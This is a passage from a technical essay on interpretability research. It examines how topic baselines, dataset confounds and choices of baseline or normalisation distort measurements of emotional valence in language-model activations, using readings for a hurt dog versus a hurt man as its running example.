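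GPT-2 splits less common words into several tokens. On a larger list of ratings, the correlation for these words peaked at 0.46, in layer 8, while the correlation for single-token words was already 0.70 in the embedding table. The comparison doesn't control for frequency, but it fits the idea that a model only partly learns the associations of rare words.

BERT looks worse on some measures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Representing affect information in word embeddings*, concluded that standard BERT does not prominently encode valence unless it has been trained on emotion or is given the words in emotional contexts. When they gave the model single words, the main axis of variation among the resulting vectors accounted for 29% of the variance but had a correlation of only 0.015 with human valence ratings. The similarities between 80 emotion words also matched human ratings weakly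 (0.12, compared with 0.27 for GloVe).

Yet a linear classifier could sort words into positive and negative from the same BERT vectors with 76% accuracy, about as well as from GloVe vectors (75%). On 130 strongly emotional words, it reached 93%. So the BERT vectors contained information about valence, but valence was not one of the main ways in which they differed from one another.

Training on text labeled for emotion did not consistently help either. When Zhang and colleagues used a version of BERT trained on 58,000 Reddit comments with such labels, the classifier's accuracy fell to 68%. It rose to 85% when they ran BERT over film reviews and combined each word's vectors from all its appearances. The reviews' emotional language may have caused this improvement, but combining many appearances of a word could also have made its vector more reliable.

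### Newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 find valence in every family of models they examine. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with sparse autoencoders. These split an activation into many features that are mostly inactive and ideally each stand for one recognisable thing. The researchers identified the features that responded to words for 26 emotions in English and Chinese, then used them to predict human ratings of about 25,000 words. The features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the complete set, while features outside both emotion sets did worse. Predictions were more accurate for valence than for arousal.

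A predictor can score well on such a test by recognising related words. If it has seen the rating for "pleasure", it can guess the one for "pleasures" without having learned anything general about valence. Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, prevented this by putting each family of related words entirely in either the training set or the test set. They tested twelve recent text encoders, models that turn a text into one vector, using ratings from a list of about 55,000 terms. With the best encoder, a small neural network explained 68% of the variance in valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) together, and a linear predictor explained 64%. With the worst encoder, the figures were 48% and 41%.

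Models also represent the emotional tone of whole texts. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained classifiers to recognise seven categories (six emotions and neutral) from the activation at the last token of a Reddit-style comment. Before the first layer, accuracy was at chance, because the last token's embedding contains no information about the rest of the comment. A quarter of the way through the network, accuracy was 64% in Qwen3-4B and 74% in Llama 3.2-3B. The tone of an opening passage remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. In a conversation about a dead dog, the activation at the reply position could therefore still encode the sadness of the user's first message after the user asks about something else.

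Emotion directions are also fairly similar across different kinds of text. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used artificial sentences to find emotion directions in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, then compared them with directions from eight collections of human writing, including tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories. The average cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94. Individual emotions were harder to tell apart, with average accuracy between 39% and 47% on the human texts.

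Models' explicit answers also match people's. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4o's and people's valence ratings of a set of photographs, though the model's ratings varied less across simulated participants than human ratings did across real ones.

These results are all consistent with the topic-baseline explanation of the hurt dog example. People rate "funeral" as unpleasant because funerals are sad, but a model can arrive at the same rating because people write sadly about them. A test that scores a model on how closely it matches such ratings therefore largely measures how well the model has learned the baselines.

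### Are positive words more common?

Word frequency and emotional valence are related in ordinary language, which makes them harder to separate. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2012), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, found that people use positive words more often than negative ones in English, German and Spanish. Warriner (2014), in *The Interplay of Language and Emotion*, reached a similar conclusion in work with Victor Kuperman that distinguished the number of different words from how often people use them. They found that people use positive words more often, while the vocabulary itself leans towards emotional words with high arousal and neutral words with low arousal. This pattern in the vocabulary also complicates measurement, because a researcher who picks words with strong valence will tend to pick words with high arousal as well.

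Positivity is only weakly related to word frequency, however. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) paid native speakers to rate the most common words in 24 collections of text in ten languages. The scale ran from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), and each word received 50 ratings. The median was above the neutral 5 in every collection, but rare words were nearly as positive as common ones. The average rating typically fell by about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking.

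*Reply to Garcia et al* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of +0.105 between positivity and the logarithm of frequency in English books, using the critics' word list. Dodds and colleagues objected that this list included words from Twitter such as "lolz", which are rare in books for reasons unrelated to feeling. On their own list of the 5,000 most common words in books, the correlation between positivity and frequency rank was −0.042. Since the most common word has rank 1, both numbers mean that common words are slightly more positive. Even on the critics' list, a word a thousand times as common as another is on average only about 0.27 points more positive on the nine-point scale.

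Such a small difference can't account for much of a gap between "dog" and "man", which are both very common words. But although frequency and valence are only weakly correlated across the language, the pleasant words a researcher chooses for a valence score may be much more common than the unpleasant ones. Word embeddings can turn that difference in frequency into an apparent difference in valence, as happened with the Black names in tweets.

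### How readers respond to a beaten dog

Levin and colleagues' experiment with fictitious news reports is still the best evidence on how people react to harmed pets. According to Action News Jax, the report described how an unknown assailant attacked the victim with a baseball bat, leaving them unconscious with a broken leg and multiple cuts. The victim was a one-year-old infant, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog.

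Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering* reports that each student read one version and rated 16 emotions on seven-point scales. Six of these, including "sympathetic", "tender" and "moved", measured empathy. The infant received the most empathy and the adult human the least. The adult dog scored significantly lower than the infant, but not significantly lower than the puppy.

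Levin and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would matter more than species. They explain the result by suggesting that students saw a dog of any age as dependent, much like a child, but thought a grown man or woman could have got away. If so, the students imagined somewhat different events from the same words, depending on whether they thought the victim could have fought back or run. A language model might fill in such details too, so a reading that seems to depend on who the victim is could partly depend on what the model infers about the attack.

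The experiment varied only species and age. It didn't test the effect of ownership or compare dogs with other animals, so we can't tell from it whether readers would have felt less for a pig or more for their own dog.

### From feeling to text to activations

The idea that people write about hurt dogs with the same extra feeling is an inference. The students read what the experimenters gave them, but people on the web choose what to write about. A man's injury may be described in a long post by his sister or in a chapter of a novel, while many injured dogs appear only in veterinary records or in questions about the cost of surgery. Developers also filter their training text, which could change the mixture further.

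No published study seems to have measured how emotional the text about harmed pets is in a training corpus, compared with text about harmed people. A simple study would sample paragraphs about injured dogs and injured men from an open corpus such as Dolma and ask people to rate the valence and arousal of each. The raters should not know whether the victim is a dog or a man, because if they are like the students, they may rate the same sentence as sadder when it is about a dog. Blanking out "dog" would not always hide the victim's species, since the paragraph may also mention a paw or a vet.

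The link from text to activations has better support. GPT-2 and BERT learned from text alone, so the agreement between their vectors and human ratings must come from the text. But tests of this agreement mostly concern single words, and they compare trained models with ratings. They don't show how much a valence reading would change if the training text became more emotional. Researchers can test that more directly by fine-tuning models on different texts about animal welfare.

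The size of any baseline for the sentence "someone hurt the dog" is therefore still a guess, but the students' answers suggest a comparison. If people write with the sympathies the students reported, and a model's readings follow the tone of that text, a beaten infant should get at least as negative a reading as a beaten dog, and a beaten man a less negative one than either. If a model gave the dog a much more negative reading than the infant, that result would need another explanation.

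## How a valence direction is built, and where topic leaks in

Researchers compute a valence direction from positive and negative example texts, and anything that differs between the two sets, including topic, can become part of the direction. As a result, the direction can give a text about a hurt dog an unusually negative reading, regardless of what the model has learned about dogs.

### A direction with a pet component

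For a set $P$ of positive texts and a set $N$ of negative texts, the difference in means is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for text $i$. Imagine a model whose activations contain only two numbers. The first is how pleasant the text is, and the second is 1 if the text mentions a pet and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher collects four positive texts, one of which mentions a pet, and four negative texts, three of which do. The averages are (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.75), so

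$$v = (1,\ 0.25) - (-1,\ 0.75) = (2,\ -0.5)$$

The second number should be zero. It is negative only because the researcher's unpleasant texts contained more pets than the pleasant ones. The table compares projections onto this direction with projections onto (2, 0), the direction the researcher would have found if both sets of texts had contained the same number of pets.

| Sentence | Activation | Reading on (2, 0) | Reading on (2, −0.5) |
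|---|---|---|---|
| The train left at noon | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The dog is in the garden | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.24 |
| Someone hurt the man | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| Someone hurt the dog | (−1, 1) | −1.00 | −1.21 |

The dog in the garden now looks mildly unfortunate, and the hurt dog looks worse off than the hurt man, although this model represents the two injuries as equally bad. The AUC is still 1, as in the earlier example of hospitals and beaches.

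Balancing the texts corrects the direction, but it doesn't remove a topic baseline that the model has learned. If the model represented the dog in the garden at (−0.2, 1) because its training text contained so many sad stories about dogs, even the balanced direction would give a reading of −0.2. A pet effect in a measurement can therefore come from the researcher's examples, from the model's training text, or from both.

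### What a "medical" direction contained

Real directions can mix many more things than this. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took apart a direction meant to represent medicine. They computed it in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the average activation on biomedical questions and answers minus the average on general instructions and answers. To find its parts, they matched each medical activation with the most similar general one, subtracted the general activation from the medical one, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 features on the differences. They then steered the model with each feature's direction and had GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed.

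At one layer of Qwen, the parts included cell-signalling vocabulary, jargon about treatments and procedures, talk of diseases and complications, and a tendency to present any subject in terms of research findings. At one layer of Llama, one part made the model use the word "patients" a lot. Only some of this is medicine, and the research framing probably arose because the questions were about published studies.

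A second direction, meant to represent unsafe answers, had parts for hacking, explosives and human trafficking, and one for social media. At one layer of Qwen, the whole direction mostly represented cyberattacks. A researcher who knew only its label could have taken a low score to mean that a text was safe, when it may only have meant that the text wasn't about computers. A "negative" direction computed mainly from stories of bereavement could mislead in the same way.

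Hiramatsu and colleagues present their results as proof that such parts exist, not as a complete list. They also used language models to select parts that were distinct and relevant enough to keep, which explains some of the parts' apparent consistency. Medical questions and general instructions differ in many ways, so a mixed direction is unsurprising. Comparing texts on the same topics should give a cleaner direction.

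### How Anthropic balanced its topics

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same topics for every emotion when they found the emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a letter in a second-hand book. For every combination, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels the emotion, 205,200 in total. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations.

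The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged again over all the stories for an emotion, then subtracted the mean across emotions. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$,

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

Valence is the main way in which the 171 vectors differ from one another. It is found after the vectors are built, without a separate set of positive and negative texts. This axis accounted for 26% of their variation. Across the 45 emotions also rated in an earlier study, its correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness was 0.81.

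To see what the shared topics achieve, one can write the average activation for emotion $e$ and topic $t$ as a sum:

$$h_{e,t} = m + a_e + b_t + c_{e,t}$$

Here $m$ is common to all the stories, $a_e$ comes from the emotion, $b_t$ comes from the topic, and $c_{e,t}$ is whatever is peculiar to that emotion in that topic. Averaging over the topics and subtracting the overall mean gives

$$v_e = (a_e - \bar a) + (\bar c_e - \bar c)$$

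where the bars denote averages. The topic term $b_t$ has gone, because every emotion has the same 100 topics. If stories about eviction notices shift the activation in some way, they shift it equally for "happy" and "sad". The interaction between topic and emotion, $c_{e,t}$, doesn't have to cancel.

Two of the published sample stories show such an interaction. In both, someone learns that a tree they planted is gone. In the "happy" story, a woman planted it when her brother was ill, but he recovered, and the tree has made way for a children's hospital wing. In the "guilty" story, a man planted it with a college roommate who has since died of cancer. If deaths are more common in the stories for unpleasant emotions, the vectors for those emotions will partly represent death, and even a flatly worded report that someone died will activate them.

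Money may be another example. The "desperate" vector raises the probability of the word "bankrupt", which describes a circumstance, not a feeling. Desperate characters in stories are often short of money, and in one sample a man's rent cheque has bounced.

Only two of the 100 topics mention pets: a neighbour's dog that keeps getting into the yard, and two roommates who disagree about getting a pet. Neither is about a hurt pet. Even within these topics, the emotion affects which animal appears and what happens with it. A "loving" character gets up early to meet the neighbour's Border Collie, a "nervous" one dreads sharing a flat with a hamster, and a "desperate" one begs her roommate for fish.

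Those two topics should have little effect on the vectors. On a scale where 1 means a story is full of pets, suppose "loving" stories on the two topics average 0.9 and "angry" ones average 0.3, because the angry characters mostly think about the fence. Across 100 topics, the difference is 0.6 × 2/100 = 0.012, compared with 0.5 in the toy example above.

But Claude could also put pets into stories on other topics. If one "sad" story in twenty mentioned a dead cat and no "happy" story mentioned any pet, the difference would be 0.05, about four times as large. Anything Claude had learned from its training text about what makes people sad could affect the plots it chose, and through them the vectors. No one has published a count of the pets in all 205,200 stories, although counting them would be easy.

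### What neutral text cannot remove

Anthropic's researchers found that things other than emotion could still affect readings on their vectors. As a correction, they generated neutral dialogues about matters such as programming, history and office work, and found the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They took enough of these to cover 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

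$$v' = v - \sum_i (u_i \cdot v)\, u_i$$

where the $u_i$ are the components, each of length 1. If neutral text varies along a direction, the reasoning goes, that direction probably has little to do with emotion.

In the toy example, this correction can work perfectly. Some neutral texts mention pets and others don't, so the second number varies among them. Removing that component turns (2, −0.5) into (2, 0). In a real model, the correction works only if pets are a major source of variation among the neutral texts. If three dialogues in a thousand are about dogs, the pet direction will not be among the leading components, so the correction will leave it in place.

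A more basic limit is that the correction uses neutral text to find what to remove, so it can't remove something that appears only in emotional text. This follows from how the method works, but nobody seems to have tested it. Suppose the toy activations had a third number, equal to 1 when a text describes a suffering pet and 0 otherwise. It would be 0 in every neutral text, so no principal component would include it. If the negative examples contained more suffering pets than the positive ones, the direction might start out as (2, −0.5, −0.4), and the correction would turn it into (2, 0, −0.4).

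The dog in the garden would now score 0, as it should, but the hurt man would score −0.98 and the hurt dog −1.18. A researcher who checked the direction on neutral sentences about pets would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. This limit is very relevant to Anthropic's neutral dialogues, because the model was told to write them without any emotional content and to avoid emotionally charged topics entirely.

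Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that dataset confounds probably still affect their vectors. But the vectors respond most strongly to the parts of a story that express the emotion, and the main findings hold even without the neutral correction. In a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that score highest on a vector also illustrate its emotion. For each of twelve vectors, the five words it promotes most include no words for animals, though a small pet component wouldn't show up in such a short list.

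The check on ordinary documents is valuable because another of the team's probes failed it. They had trained that probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same artificial kinds, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion, and the researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal a confound if they come from the same source as the training examples.

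Testing whether the "sad" vector responds to sad events doesn't settle the question about pets either. One of Anthropic's twelve test prompts for the vectors comes from a user whose dog died that morning after fourteen years together. We would expect a high "sad" reading on this prompt from a vector that represents sadness, but also from one with a component for dead pets.

Berg and Kaiser built a valence direction more directly, by averaging the activations on 224 positive passages, subtracting the average on 224 negative ones, and then removing the first ten principal components of the activations on 96 neutral passages. The positive passages expressed contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and the negative ones expressed distress, frustration, weariness and dread. Three of the four positive states are calm and three of the four negative ones are tense, so the direction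 may include some arousal as well as valence. If the neutral passages are all similarly calm, removing their components won't correct this.

One remedy is to include emotional text among the controls, as Tagliabue and colleagues did for their pain direction. They searched a large corpus of everyday text for what is most often associated with pain, and chose controls that each share something with it: fear, other negative emotions such as anger, bad states of the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral statements. They subtracted the average of all the controls from the average for pain, then removed the controls' principal components. For pets, the equivalent would be to include stories about upset, frightened or lost pets in both the positive and the negative texts, with good endings in the positive set and bad endings in the negative set.

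### The same recipe on an open model

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. The reproduction used the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories, and 200 neutral dialogues for the correction.

For nine of the twelve test prompts, the vector for the intended emotion gave the highest of the twelve readings. Readings mostly changed in the expected direction when a number in the prompt made a situation more serious, as in Anthropic's drug-dose test. The vectors also predicted which activities the model preferred. The correlation between the "hostile" reading and preference was −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude.

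Steering gave very different results in the two models. In Claude, adding a vector whose readings were higher for preferred activities increased the model's preference for the steered activities, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.85. In Llama the correlation was −0.962, so adding such a vector reduced preference on average. Only 3 of 35 emotions shifted preferences in the expected direction.

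The shifts were also tiny. Steering with "hostile" changed the average Elo rating by +0.7 in Llama, compared with −303 in Claude. Llama's ratings had a range about 3.6 times narrower, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Hong also had to guess some details, and steered at one layer, whereas Anthropic seems to have steered at several.

Hong attributes the reversal to the mix of activities. Positive emotions raised the ratings of helpful and engaging activities but lowered those of unsafe and unpleasant ones by more, so the average fell. In an earlier version with only four categories of activity, "grateful" had raised the average slightly. This explanation is plausible, but Claude showed no such reversal across all eight categories, so the two models must also differ in how they respond.

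The report gives "cosine similarities" from −1.5 to 2.0, but a cosine must lie between −1 and 1, so these are probably projections. Their sizes can't be compared with Claude's.

The reproduction shows that the method also finds usable emotion vectors in a much smaller model. It included no test for topic leakage, and any bias from the design of the stories would probably appear in both models.

### The comparison set changes the answer

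Even with perfectly clean texts, a direction depends on which baseline researchers subtract. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for unpleasantness and one for hurt, with neutral text at (0, 0), fear at (3, 0) and pain at (3, 2). Measured from neutral text, the fear direction is (3, 0) and the pain direction is (3, 2), and their cosine similarity is 0.83. If researchers instead measure pain from the average of the neutral and fearful texts, its direction is (1.5, 2) and the similarity falls to 0.60. If they measure it from fear alone, its direction is (0, 2) and the similarity is 0.

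Tagliabue and colleagues report how much this matters in real models. They had two pain directions, one from naturally worded sentences and one from sentences with a fixed template. They originally computed the pain directions relative to all the controls pooled together, but the fear and negative emotion directions relative to neutral text. They then recomputed all the directions with the same baseline, first neutral text and then the pooled controls. The first three rows below show cosine similarities averaged over models. The averages for the new baselines cover 23 of the 25 models.

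| Directions compared | Own recipe | Neutral baseline | Pooled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain (natural wording) and fear | +0.12 | +0.58 | +0.08 |
| Pain (natural wording) and negative emotion | +0.21 | +0.77 | +0.14 |
| The two pain directions | +0.60 | +0.92 | +0.80 |

In the first column alone, pain and fear look nearly unrelated. With neutral text as the baseline, pain resembles negative emotion (+0.77) more than fear does (+0.66). Both results are correct. The neutral baseline shows how much of the pain direction is general unpleasantness, while the pooled controls show what remains after most of that unpleasantness is subtracted.

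The study's own recipe produces a pain direction that overlaps more with sadness (+0.38) than with fear or negative emotion. The researchers point out that sadness is the control closest in content to psychological suffering. But they also left sadness out of the controls they subtracted, which would by itself leave more of it in the pain direction.

A direction for hurt dogs would have the same problem. If researchers measured it against sentences about trains and weather, it would mostly represent the fact that injuries are bad, and would look almost identical to a direction for hurt men. Measuring it against sentences about hurt men instead would leave only what distinguishes the dog. That is closer to what researchers want to know, but it would include the topic baseline as well as any identity effect.

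### What z-scores hide

Converting readings to z-scores adds another comparison set, the pool of sentences being scored. Suppose half the sentences in a pool are about hurt men and read −2, and the other half are about hurt dogs and read −3. The mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the sentences about men get a z-score of +1 and those about dogs get −1. If the sentences about dogs had read −2.01 instead, the z-scores would be the same. The z-scores therefore don't show that all the readings are negative, or that the gap between the two groups may be trivial.

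Adding ordinary sentences to the pool changes the scores but not their order, because z-scoring only shifts and rescales the readings on a direction. If 80% of the pool is small talk with a reading of 0, and the original sentences about hurt men and hurt dogs make up 10% each, the men score −1.5 and the dogs −2.4.

In the pain study, the pool was 420 conversation scenarios used to test whose harm the pain direction responds to. Of these, 220 involved harm directed at the model, 100 described a user's suffering, and 100 were ordinary. Zero is therefore the average of a mostly unpleasant pool, so a score below zero doesn't mean that a scenario is pleasant or free of pain.

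Comparing z-scores across directions is also risky. Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear and +0.23 on pain, and Tagliabue and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats them more as a threat than as a present harm. But the scores show only that these threats stand out from the rest of the pool more on the fear direction. Each direction's readings have their own mean and spread, so the z-scores don't show which raw response was stronger.

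### Features labelled "pain"

Researchers could look for an existing direction instead of building one. Sparse autoencoders supply thousands of features, many labeled with a description of the texts in which they are active, so researchers could search the labels for "pain" or "animal cruelty" and measure how active the matching features are.

Tagliabue and colleagues tried this for pain in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B before they turned to difference in means. They compared painful sentences with controls in 15 ways, took the 50 features that differed most in each comparison, and kept those that appeared in at least three comparisons. None of the 110 remaining features reliably tracked pain. Many responded to people expressing feelings, to negative valence in general, or to situations of injury, escape and recovery. One feature appeared in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and its label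 described the user expressing a subjective emotional experience.

Only one of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort" was active, in one or two comparisons. None became active even when the researchers put the statement "I am a human in pain" before the painful sentences. Yet all three models completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with "Pain", so they evidently encode the information. It may be spread over features with other labels, or lie along a direction that the autoencoder doesn't separate cleanly. The models may also have no single representation of pain and instead combine several others.

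A feature labelled "animal suffering" could therefore be a detector for campaign leaflets or veterinary notes, and a model could represent hurt pets even if no feature has that label. Features are more trustworthy when researchers choose them by their effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues, for example, labelled each feature by what steering with it did, then checked whether the label fitted the effect on new instructions.

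### Units, layers and selection rules

Some apparent findings come from choices unrelated to the example texts, such as how strongly a direction is added. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested steering on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. When they added these directions at a fixed raw strength, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models, as if it were an ability that emerges with size.

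But the same raw strength produces a different relative change in each model, because both the directions and the activations vary in length. The added vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation it changed. The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected for this, when they changed how they measured the effect, and when they chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. Their best estimate still rises slightly with model size, and a moderate trend remains possible given the data.

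Other findings depended on how the researchers selected neurons. When they removed the neurons most important for Chinese or English, the effect was clearly specific to Chinese in all 17 models but to English in only five. When they instead removed the neurons most active for each language, the effect was specific to Chinese in seven of the nine models tested, and to English in seven.

These problems would affect any comparison of pet readings between models. Suppose the readings for a hurt dog and a hurt man differ by 3 units in one model and 6 in another. If typical activations are 30 units long in the first model and 90 in the second, the gaps are 10% and 6.7% of that length, so the second model has the larger raw gap but the smaller relative one. Wu and colleagues caution that even after dividing by typical activation length, equal percentages may not have equal effects.

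The one result that held up in every model was that a linear formula could use the activation at a city's name to estimate the latitude and longitude of cities that were not used to fit it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that reading out a location involves no steering or selection of neurons. Reading valence by projection doesn't involve them either, which is encouraging. However, researchers can check the estimates against a city's true coordinates, which are known independently of what people write about it, and they have no such reference for the valence of something like a hurt dog.

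## Holding the topic fixed while changing the outcome

A topic baseline affects the reading for a text about a dog's operation in the same way whether the dog recovers or dies. Researchers can therefore compare the readings for two texts on the same topic with opposite outcomes. If the topic alone produces the readings, they should be about the same. If the model also responds to the outcome, one reading should be above that of a neutral text on the topic and the other below it.

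With the same terms for topic, event, victim and wording as before, the difference between the two texts is

$$r_{\text{recovers}} - r_{\text{dies}} \approx (e_{\text{recovers}} - e_{\text{dies}}) + (w_{\text{recovers}} - w_{\text{dies}})$$

The topic and victim terms both cancel. Because both texts are about the same dog, such a pair can't reveal an effect of the victim's identity. The outcome and any difference in wording remain, and the wording term causes most of the trouble in practice.

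The cancellation also depends on how broadly one defines the topic. Both texts are about dogs that need surgery, but people write about dogs that died in a different tone than they use for dogs that survived. The suspected confound in pet readings is the tone people use for the narrower topic, which changes with the outcome and so does not cancel.

### Accepted, rejected or emailed

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, wrote 100 sets of three prompts about academia, careers and personal life. In one set, the speaker has just been accepted into a dream PhD programme, rejected from it, or received an email about it. The email prompt is the neutral baseline for the other two. The models were small and post-trained: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 3B.

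Venkatesh scored the words that each model was about to produce. If $P$ is a list of positive words, $N$ a list of negative ones, and $p_i$ the probability of word $i$ as the next token, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\log p_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N}\log p_j$$

If every positive word had a probability of 1% and every negative word 0.1%, the score would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The positive list includes "congratulations" and "thrilled". The "negative" list is "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", and only the last of these is an obvious reaction to bad news. A low score could therefore mean that the model was about to give a flat reply rather than a sad one. This matters little for the averages. With two other pairs of lists, whose negative words included "unfortunately" and "failed", the average effects of good and bad news had the same signs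 in every model.

A prompt's gap is its score minus the neutral prompt's score. Venkatesh counted a set as a flip if the gap was positive for good news and negative for bad news. The flip rates were 69%, 80% and 85%, and Venkatesh concludes that these rates rule out topic detection.

### What the flip rate adds

The paper also reports how often each gap had the right sign separately, and these accuracies almost determine the flip rate.

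| Model | Good news correct | Bad news correct | Product | Lowest possible flip rate | Reported flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 84% | 85% |

The product is the flip rate expected if success on good news were independent of success on bad news in the same set. The reported rates are all within about one percentage point of it. They also could not have been much lower. Llama got 21 good-news prompts and 12 bad-news prompts wrong, so even if no set contained both errors, 67 of the 100 sets would still flip.

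Venkatesh compares the flip rates with a chance level of 50% but does not derive it. The real chance level is lower. If only the topic mattered, the three scores in a set would differ only by noise. A flip requires one of the six possible orders (good news highest, neutral in the middle, bad news lowest), so about 17% of sets would flip by chance. If good and bad news both shifted the score in the same direction relative to the neutral email, almost no sets would flip.

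The results refute the idea that these models respond only to the mention of a PhD programme, and they do so more clearly than the paper claims. The sign accuracies already showed this. A model that gave both news prompts in a set the same score could get the sign right for at most one of them, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. The actual sums are 167%, 178% and 184%.

A flip can also occur with a topic baseline of any size. Suppose a model gives a reading of −0.4 when the vet saved the dog, −1.0 when the vet weighed the dog, and −2.5 when the vet lost the dog. The gaps from the neutral prompt are +0.6 and −1.5, which counts as a flip even though the baseline is −1.0. Subtracting the neutral reading removes that baseline, which is what a researcher studying pets would want to measure.

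The flip test also has two smaller problems. The score comes from the model's output, so the test doesn't directly examine any valence direction in the residual stream. The topic also may not have stayed fixed in every set, since one published example groups a bad-news prompt about regaining lost weight with good-news and neutral prompts about a hiking trail.

### Words with their own valence

A crude program could pass most of this test by adding up fixed word values. If "accepted" counts as +1, "rejected" as −1 and every other word as 0, the total for the PhD prompts changes sign with the outcome, even though the program has no information about what a PhD is.

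Some of Venkatesh's prompts are harder for such a program. In one set, the speaker's contract "was renewed" or "was not renewed", so "renewed" appears in both. In another, biopsy results come back "benign" or "positive", where "positive" is the bad news. Separate results for prompts like these would be more informative than the overall flip rate, but the paper breaks its results down only by domain.

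A classifier can often identify a text's emotion from word counts alone. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), one that used only weighted word counts was correct 54.6% of the time, when chance was 10%. The best classifier trained on a model's activations reached 63.6%. For one of its tests of moral content, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a classifier trained on activations to beat word counts by at least 10 percentage points. The emotion classifier's 9-point lead would narrowly miss that threshold. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) also found that valence is partly present in the token embeddings of Gemma 2 27B, before the model combines any words.

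Venkatesh's own results on layers fit a word-level explanation for bad news. Venkatesh used activation patching to find which layers carry the difference between two prompts. This involves running the model on the good-news prompt, storing its activations, and then swapping them into a run on the neutral prompt, one layer at a time. If the score rises towards the good-news score, the swapped layer carried relevant information. The effect typically peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news, but only 14% to 27% of the way through for bad news.

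The paper compares this difference to the human tendency to process threats faster than rewards. It also offers what it calls a simpler explanation, that words such as "rejected" and "denied" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect without much context. If so, the early peak suggests that much of the bad-news effect comes from individual words, and the claim that the models track outcomes is weaker for bad news than for good.

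The early peak could even be an artifact of how the paper defines it, which is as the layer with the maximum change in the score after patching. Bad news lowers the score, so if the calculation kept the minus sign, the "maximum" would be the layer where patching lowered the score least rather than most. The definition doesn't make clear whether Venkatesh ignored the sign. The steering results don't resolve this. Adding the good-news direction made the score more positive for at least 92% of neutral prompts in every model, but the bad-news direction had only a weak effect in the two Qwen models.

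### Changing only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues avoided words like "accepted" and "rejected" by changing only a number. In one prompt, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they have taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain. According to Anthropic's summary, the "afraid" reading at the reply position rises and the "calm" reading falls as the dose increases from safe to life-threatening.

A second version of the prompt is even harder to explain at the level of individual words. The user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, feels great, has no more pain, and wants help getting more. The tone is cheerful at both doses, so adding up the valence of the words would give a pleasant result even for the overdose. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference between the readings in early layers at the digit that differs. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the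 larger dose, and the difference was greatest at the reply position, so the model had evidently combined the number with the drug.

They found a similar progression when a user denied having a feeling. In early layers, the reading at the emotion word was about equally high whether the user reported "feeling" or "not feeling" that emotion. In late layers, it stayed high for "feeling" but dropped to near zero for "not feeling". A researcher who took readings from an early layer could therefore get equally negative results for "the dog was hurt" and "the dog was not hurt".

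Even the dose test does not rule out a narrow topic baseline. Most text that mentions 8,000 mg of Tylenol is about overdoses, so the model could have learned to associate that amount with alarm without comparing it to a safe dose. Amounts that are rarely mentioned, such as 7,350 mg, would be a better test. If the reading rose smoothly with the dose across many such amounts, it would be unlikely that the model had just memorized particular numbers.

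### Scenes without emotion words

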